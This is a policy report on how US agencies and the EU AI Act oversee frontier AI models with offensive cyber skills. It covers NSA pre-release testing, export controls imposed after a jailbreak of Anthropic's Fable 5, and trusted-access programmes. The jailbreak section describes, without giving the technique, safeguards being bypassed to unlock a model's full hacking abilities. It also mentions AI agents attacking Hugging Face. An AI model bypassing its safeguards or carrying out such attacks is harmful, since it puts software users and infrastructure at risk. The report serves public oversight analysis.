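Any delay by the government shortens its own testing time. If the NSA answered on 15 February, testers would have only 14 days before the release to partners, unless the developer chose to postpone it. If testers found a serious jailbreak on 25 February, the developer would have four days to fix it, but the order wouldn't require a fix. The order also doesn't cover a developer that skips the partner stage and releases a model to everyone at once. In that case, the 30 days would presumably run before public release, as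 the press described.

### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ended on 1 August. Two days later a White House official said the framework was complete, but would not say what it contained or when companies would start using it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the official said the administration was also talking to "many more" companies.

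Officials went through the framework at the White House on 4 August with invited companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources said smaller companies also attended, but a source told Nolan that only a handful of firms were there. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House did not plan to publish the document, so firms without an invitation knew little about it. Allied governments did not know whether they could be trusted partners. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reported that administration officials nevertheless told the companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework.

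Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people briefed on the meetings. They told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either term. Officials from several parts of the administration would review the models, and they encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they will release. Testing a near-final version should make the results more relevant to the product customers get, but it leaves less time to make changes before release.

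The models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them, and "employees" would have limited access. Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff, which would make this a notable restriction, because companies often use new models internally long before release. But the order calls for protection against insider risk when the government has access, so the limit may be meant for government employees.

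The exclusion of open-weight models seems fairly well established, though the text that would confirm it is secret. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported it in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Axios's sources added that the framework expressly rules out reading it as a restriction on open models after release. The order itself defines a covered model only by its cyber capabilities, without distinguishing open models from closed ones. Nolan found that companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model anyway.

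On 27 August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Under the order, the 30 days apply only to covered models. The agency's wish for wider access is understandable, because it can hardly tell which models exceed the threshold if it tests only those whose developers request it.

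The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and the White House does not appear to have released it since. It has been more open about its accord with technology companies. On 3 December it announced that the signatories had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and would aim for a board committee to review their compliance by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports. The accord had left out these dates, among other things.

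### The review of GPT-6 Astra

The best-known review under the new arrangement is that of GPT-6 Astra, the first model that OpenAI classed as having critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Axios in early September that the company did not have to submit the model but "we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit. He called the process productive.

Altman's remarks are good evidence that a review took place, since the administration could easily have contradicted him. But they do not establish how many days the testers had, whether the NSA formally designated Astra as covered, what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed the model in response. According to CBS News, neither the administration nor the company has to publish results or even say that a review happened. Companies can therefore mention only the reviews that reflect well on them.

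The government had examined models before the framework existed. It worked with OpenAI ahead of the July release of GPT-5.6, and Google said that month that it had given the government advance access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, according to Forlini. The framework may mostly have put existing practice into writing, but its effect is hard to judge without the text.

### How much secrecy is justified

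Secrecy is easiest to defend for the benchmark. A developer that knew the test tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a foreign intelligence service could learn from them what the NSA considers dangerous. Publishing detailed results immediately would also be a mistake if they described a working jailbreak or an unpatched vulnerability. Companies are also probably more willing to give the government an unreleased model if they trust it to keep what it learns confidential.

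None of this is a strong reason to hide the procedure. An attacker gains little from knowing how a developer applies, how long officials take to answer or who may become a trusted partner. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official who defended keeping the framework private did not claim it was classified, telling Axios, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them."

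The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. Tim Harper of the center told CBS News that the public has a right to know how the government interprets the law. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies for stricter AI rules, argued that rules meant to protect the public don't work if only technology companies can read them.

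The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, is more concerned about errors. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, and that no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluations, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add delay and expense, but the FAS considers this manageable because the centres already have the contracts and secure facilities. The best argument for secrecy is that it protects the test tasks, and the proposal would still keep those secret. The criteria for partners seem especially easy to publish.

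Smaller developers that officials never briefed may stay out of voluntary testing because they don't know enough about the process to join, according to Semafor. Some open-weight developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, though others see an advantage in facing fewer hurdles than the market leaders.

The exemption for open models looks like a more serious problem for security. Testing before release is most valuable for models that nobody can recall afterwards, and the framework apparently leaves them out. A voluntary American process could never have done much about Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said of two Chinese models in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." But Meta and Nvidia also develop open models,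 and officials met with both companies.

### Whether a voluntary review is enough

Voluntary review is faster to set up than legislation. The administration had a framework in two months, while Congress has yet to pass the basic rules that Altman said he had expected after testifying to it in 2023. A willing company can also supply versions of its models without safeguards, and engineers to explain them, which a reluctant company might do slowly and badly. According to the Hindustan Times article, David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, and others have warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, whoever runs it.

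Critics disagree about whether the arrangement is too weak or too strong. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, another think tank, wanted a predictable process set by statute and complained that the current one concentrates uncertainty on a few developers of closed models. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". A bill introduced in November would make NSA review compulsory.

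Thierer's description is legally wrong, because a developer can decline the review and release its model anyway. But he has a point in practice. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and after the export controls in June no large developer could be sure that it could decline without consequences. The public can't tell whether any company has declined, because nobody has to disclose it. Publishing the procedure and a list of the models reviewed would partly answer both complaints without making the review compulsory.

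Voluntary testing requires competent testers, and CAISI is short of money and leadership. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to Associated Press. One director left within days of his appointment in April, and the next resigned in July. The head of NIST has run the unit since then, alongside his main job. Two former officials told the news agency that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others hope that closer ties to the president will bring the unit more influence and money.

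The NSA may have far more resources for this work than CAISI, but it has not disclosed how many people it assigns. According to the Hindustan Times article, some officials complained that the order had given a new group a job CAISI was already doing. If the two duplicate each other's tests, a developer may spend part of its 30 days explaining the same model twice. CAISI's experience from more than 40 evaluations could be useful to the NSA if they share the work and the people who did those evaluations are still at CAISI.

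## Government limits on who may use a model

Export controls bind developers, unlike government requests to hand over a model for testing. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before foreigners could use its two newest models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that, under its third section, creates no mandatory licence for new AI models. The department relied instead on export law, which the order did not change. Anthropic withdrew the models from all users, and Commerce dropped the requirement 18 days later.

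### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers that block hacking requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company made Fable's classifiers block many harmless requests too, so that a user who got slightly past them would probably still reach nothing dangerous.

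In a letter to Anthropic, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to get a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. He threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the ban also covered the company's foreign employees.

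The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers that night and kept its older ones running. Checking nationality at login might not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that many businesses build a model into coding tools or sales systems, where foreign staff can use it without dealing with Anthropic. The law firm describes the order as the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

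On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group of over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, came back on 1 July. That order makes sense if officials were mainly worried about who could use the model, because they could vet a hundred organisations but not the general public.

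### How use inside the United States can count as an export

The Export Administration Regulations govern the goods and technology that American companies may send abroad. Under their "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. If an employer in Ohio gives controlled blueprints to a German engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Germany. Citizens and lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule, so the employer could give the same blueprints to a German engineer with a green card without this counting as an export.

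Commerce imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send such a letter privately to a single company, and the letter takes effect without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular buyers, and the article calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

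Lutnick cited two provisions, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. One, a regulation on military intelligence, restricts exports to certain users from listed countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela. The other, a section of the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The regulation was an odd choice, according to the essay, because Lutnick applied it to all foreigners, including those from allied countries, and named no military-intelligence use for the models.

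It is also doubtful that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received any technology. Giving a foreign employee the model's weights is probably a release, but customers never see the weights. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not a release. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it.

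The essay predicts Commerce will reply that enough access to a model could transfer much of what its weights contain through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay argues that object code is a bad precedent for this reply, because object code can be reverse engineered and that has not brought it under the rule.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the legal framework plausible on its face and suggests that a model's answer could be controlled technology if someone needs it to build something such as attack software. But that would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters failed to stop such answers. He also notes that in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access,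 which would have been unnecessary if the law already clearly covered it.

Four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires for emerging technology, and whether other public models had the same capability (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the government may well try the same argument again before any court has ruled on it.

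### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that somebody got past Fable's safeguards, but they disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded. Anthropic attributes the jailbreak's discovery to researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He claimed that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness". According to the article, Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave Fable users the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Its sources also said the government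 had told Anthropic that this release would be the first test of the new executive order.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and just asked Anthropic to take Fable down within 90 minutes. The sides also dispute where Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was that day. The official said the company had claimed he was at a wellness retreat and couldn't be reached. The source denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

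The accounts of the refusal may be compatible, because a company can decline to withdraw a product at 90 minutes' notice and still be willing to repair it. Bove cites a Politico report that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily, which fits that reading.

The disagreement about severity is harder to resolve. Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report and found that Fable had identified several software flaws and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. In Anthropic's tests, three less capable models, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had reached only routine defensive work.

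Anthropic had a strong interest in concluding that other models could do what Fable did in the report, but it named the models, so others can check the claim. The government has published no comparable evidence. Kessler told Congress that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, not because of a phone call, and pointed to CAISI as the body that does such assessments. Anthropic's tests show that other models could match what Fable did, but not necessarily that the technique could have got nothing worse out of Fable. Finding out would require trying the technique on more dangerous tasks. The administration's claim about Mythos 5's full abilities concerns that possibility.

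Some observers suspected that the jailbreak was not the only reason for the export order. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible worry that a China-linked group would use the jailbreak to access Mythos, but its sources are anonymous. The government's treatment of OpenAI later that month makes it less likely that hostility to Anthropic fully explains the order.

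### What Anthropic agreed to

When the controls ended on 30 June, Anthropic published four commitments to the government:

- For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give designated officials expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help them test both.
- It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share the new safeguards it builds in response. It will also send officials its threat reports before publication and join the government's clearinghouse for software flaws.
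- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government testing and research.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

None of these commitments includes a number. A week of early access might satisfy the first as well as a month would, and Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant.

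Lutnick described the terms differently. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report any malicious activity to the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, adds that Commerce could restore the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed. Lutnick's version has no exception for minor incidents, and Anthropic could lose its foreign customers if circumstances changed, even if it met every commitment.

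Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. Techopedia says CAISI verified that figure, but in its own post Anthropic attributes to CAISI only the more general judgement that the old and new safeguards are both extraordinarily strong. As part of the settlement's effect on Fable's customers, the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

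### A scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic argued that the June dispute was so hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, it began drafting a scale with four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker, widely available tools can do the same | The jailbreak speeds up even experts a lot |
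| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | One technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | Anyone can find it online |

The capability criterion is probably the most useful, because it measures what an attacker gains over the tools already available. A jailbreak that makes a very capable model do something an older model does without one would score low, even if it embarrassed the developer.

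But the scale would probably not have settled the argument over Fable. The Amazon technique scores low for capability gain and breadth on Anthropic's account, but high for both on the administration's. With a common scale, the two sides would at least have known which facts to check. The draft doesn't specify who does the scoring, or what score would justify taking a model off the market. Anthropic did promise to start deploying countermeasures at once for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using against power grids with devastating effect, and to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock.

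### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 with the government for about a month by the time the model was ready for release. On 26 June it released only a limited preview to around 20 companies, each approved by the government, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the launch, but it had not expected such a severe restriction. Its launch post described the arrangement more mildly, saying that OpenAI was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government who was taking part.

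OpenAI complied but objected that such a process keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, and should not become the long-term default. Techopedia reports that Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman to warn him against a public release without prior approval. The report is second-hand but consistent with how quickly OpenAI accepted terms it disliked.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

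That is correct as a description of the June order but less convincing as a description of OpenAI's position. Commerce had just shut down a competitor's product, and Kessler told Congress that month that BIS had "tools at our disposal" for companies that don't follow the voluntary path. The restriction lasted 13 days. OpenAI maintained throughout that GPT-5.6 fell short of the company's "critical" level for cyber capability and was better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks.

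### Trusted access as developers run it

Developers were limiting access before any government asked them to. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 with Mythos Preview, which had no public version. In June it split one system into two products, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. When classifiers flag a user's request to Fable 5, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners can get answers to many such requests from Mythos 5.

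This arrangement lets most customers use the model's other abilities, but it needs constant policing. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks, a change it admits counts against it with customers. It also runs a programme for outside researchers to report jailbreaks.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* uses the name for OpenAI's most advanced cyber model, which only trusted partners can use. In September, OpenAI described Daybreak as a programme to widen access and offer less restrictive cyber safeguards. Under either description, a security company that passes the vetting can get help that the public version of the model refuses.

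Developers originally chose which partners could use their models. In June, the government approved the organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 and the first companies to get GPT-5.6. Officials may know more than a developer does about which power companies and banks most need protection, or which applicants have ties to a hostile state. But they may also favour domestic companies, and they have published no criteria that a rejected applicant could cite in an appeal.

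### The clearinghouse for flaws and patches

Defenders with powerful models find many flaws, which somebody then has to verify and get fixed. Section 2(d) of the White House's June order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for this work with the NSA, CISA and other officials. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning to avoid duplicate work, confirm that reported flaws are real, and prioritise repairs and the distribution of patches. The administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July.

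Three companies with AI tools might report the missing size check in the clinics' image program in the same week, along with dozens of false alarms. Gold Eagle is supposed to merge the three reports, discard the false alarms and tell the program's maker once, indicating how urgent the problem is. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that Gold Eagle passes on flaws through VINCE, an existing disclosure platform that Carnegie Mellon University runs. Officials also plan to search for flaws themselves, using closed models such as Anthropic's Mythos, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

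Participation in Gold Eagle is voluntary, and the initiative can't order anyone to fix anything. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that at launch the administration had not explained how it would protect the sensitive data it collects. Participants could also lose legal protection, because the 2015 law that protects businesses that share information about cyber threats was due to expire on 30 September. Mondaq advised them to look for other protections, such as contract terms, in case it did.

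National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross promised coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before", according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown but said the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to patch first. That help may be quite valuable. Google's threat researchers found that vulnerability disclosures doubled between January and July 2026, according to IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered vulnerabilities*, and few security teams have grown as much.

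Collecting unpatched flaws in one place is also risky, because a leak would give attackers a ready-made list. In October OpenAI's AI found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 69 per cent of websites. News of the flaw leaked before the coordinated disclosure, and governments and companies rushed to patch their sites or take them offline, according to IT Brew's *Massive PHP flaw highlights cybersecurity challenges in the AI era*. That leak involved a single flaw, while a clearinghouse may hold thousands. It has no reported connection with Gold Eagle.

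### Allies and firms left without access

The June order treated allies and adversaries alike, so a French hospital lost access to Fable 5 just as a Russian intelligence officer would have. As worded, the order also covered the UK AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, because the definition of a foreign person includes organisations not incorporated in the United States.

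Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. Lifting the controls restored access to Fable 5 worldwide, but not everyone who had previously had access to Mythos 5 regained it. On 30 June, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over access for Glasswing's international partners and some of its American ones.

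An organisation outside the group can still use a public model, but the model's safeguards block much of what a security team would want to ask. The other option is an open-weight model. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models, used open-weight models in July to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so a restriction meant to keep American capabilities from China may lead allied companies to rely on Chinese models for defence.

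### How much time a restriction buys

How long a restriction keeps defenders ahead depends largely on how soon someone publishes a comparable open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that two leading Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months.

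To get these figures, AISI paired each open model with a closed one that performed about as well and counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated attacks than short tasks.

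DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best closed model even at its release. The headline range therefore seems to slightly understate how far DeepSeek V4-Pro lags in carrying out a whole attack.

Newer open models still trail closed ones by several months. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together in July, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is the official account. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and finished the attack once in ten attempts. Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so the lag on this test was about five months. For GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag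 from an index of cyber benchmarks. NIST's estimate was about four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

| Open-weight model | Test | Estimated lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | 5 months | AISI |
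| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | More than 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | 6–7 months | Barry |
| GLM-5.3 | NIST's assessment | About 4 months | The Straits Times |

The lag behind closed models differs greatly between skills, and may be close to zero for finding flaws in web applications. The security firm A Security planted flaws in such applications and used seven models in turn to run its system for finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in each run, more than any of the five closed models. Those five included GPT-5.6 Sol but nothing from Anthropic.

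Open models are still worse than the leading American models at difficult exploits. AISI and CAISI tested models on 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The leading American models gained full control in 20 cases, while the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 did so in none. Open models also struggle with long attacks. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set. Restricting access to a model probably delays attackers least in finding flaws and most in combining them into a complete attack.

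The lag might be longer if closed models refuse dangerous requests. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of training its Kimi K3 model on Fable's answers. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why Kimi K3 is good at most things but weak at hacking, since Fable's classifiers would have kept the most useful hacking answers out of the training data. If so, the safeguards slow imitators as well as attackers. But the explanation is speculative, and the accusation is unproven.

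Mythos Preview provides a rough check. Anthropic announced it on 7 April, so a lag of 4 to 7 months would put a comparable open model between early August and early November. In September Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos. If Anthropic was comparing GLM-5.3 with the April version, the head start on that task lasted about four months. Software makers with early access can fix a lot of flaws in that time, but many of their customers will still be installing the patches.

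The June restrictions were much shorter. The 13 days before GPT-5.6's public release gave CAISI time for more tests but were too few for 20 companies to repair much software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, which software lacks. The objection is good for open weights but weaker for a closed model, because the developer's servers are a chokepoint. Anthropic used its own to cut off every customer within hours.

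The value of the 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 depends on disputed facts about the jailbreak. If the jailbreak gave ordinary users the full abilities of Mythos 5, the shutdown kept a dangerous tool from criminals while Anthropic built a better classifier. If Anthropic is right that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, attackers lost almost nothing. The shutdown certainly hurt defenders. More than 100 security researchers complained that the ban was hampering legitimate work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026).

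A longer restriction also benefits some organizations more than others. A bank inside Glasswing can search its own code with Mythos 5 months before criminals have anything similar. A bank outside Glasswing benefits from the patches that software makers release in the meantime, but it must wait to search the code it wrote itself until a comparable open model is released, and criminals can download that model the same day.

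## What the EU AI Act requires of developers

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, so it used export law to restrict Fable 5. The European Union has such a statute, the AI Act. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

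### Which models pose a systemic risk

The Act sorts models mainly by how much computation went into their training. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains that the AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

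The Act requires much more of developers if a model poses a "systemic risk". A model is in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach that threshold in about two weeks. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, according to Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. A company planning a very large training run may therefore have to report the model before it exists.

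The Commission can also designate a model itself. According to activemind.legal's *Article 51*, it can do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts.

The amount of computation used to train a model is a crude guide to its hacking skill. A model trained with little computation on a stronger model's answers might stay below the threshold and still write good exploits, while a much larger model that is poor at coding would exceed it. The Commission can designate the smaller model, and the larger model's developer can argue for an exception. The threshold has one clear advantage over the NSA's classified benchmark: developers can work out in advance whether a model will exceed it.

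### The four duties

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces the legal text on systemic-risk models. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it do harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible fixes;
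- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with adequate cybersecurity.

The cybersecurity duty requires developers to protect the model from theft. A model whose weights are secure could still help criminals hack hospitals, and the duty to reduce systemic risks covers that danger. Both duties also apply to developers that publish their weights, whereas the American testing framework reportedly excludes open models.

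### The steps before a release

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how much risk is too much. Independent experts drafted a Code of Practice to fill in the details, and the Commission published it in July 2025. One of its three chapters, on safety and security, is only for developers of systemic-risk models.

Cyber offence is one of four risks that every signatory to that chapter must analyse, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. Under the Code, cyber offence includes automatically discovering vulnerabilities and writing exploits, so the category covers models like Mythos Preview.

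Suppose a developer has trained a model that is good at writing exploits. Under the Code, it needs a safety framework that covers all its models, including those still in development. The developer works out how the new model could contribute to a large cyberattack, tests how well it carries out the steps involved, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards, such as classifiers or user vetting, and reassesses the model, repeating this until it finds the risk acceptable. Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* notes that a full assessment should be complete before the model goes on the market.

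The weak point is that the developer judges what risk is acceptable, using criteria from its own framework. The Code has firmer rules on how the developer reaches that judgement. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) calls for methods that are at least state-of-the-art, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. Now that AISI tests strong hacking models on simulated company networks, a developer probably couldn't use a quiz about computer security to show that such a model's risk is acceptable.

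Signatories send the AI Office two main documents. The framework is due within five business days of the company confirming it. A model report, which describes one model's risks, tests and safeguards and justifies its release, is due by the time the model goes on the market. A developer acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it delivers an interim one on time. The AI Office may therefore first see the evidence on the day that customers get the model, and the release doesn't have to wait for its approval. (Incident reports have separate deadlines.)

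The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluators, who may come from a private company, to test a model in addition to the developer's own staff. Outside evaluators aren't required if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer looked for them early enough and found nobody qualified. Few outsiders can test advanced hacking skills, so the second exception could be important.

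ASIS International, an association of security professionals, points out that the Code's security chapter covers physical security and insider risks as well as cyberattacks. A company must therefore consider that a researcher could carry the model's weights out on a drive, and that a foreign hacker could copy them remotely.

### What signing the Code changes

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). In 2025 xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act.

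Meta's refusal to sign the Code didn't free it from any duty in the Act. If the developer of a systemic-risk model doesn't follow the Code, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Signing mostly makes compliance easier to show. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects signatories to have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, which probably helps companies that have kept them.

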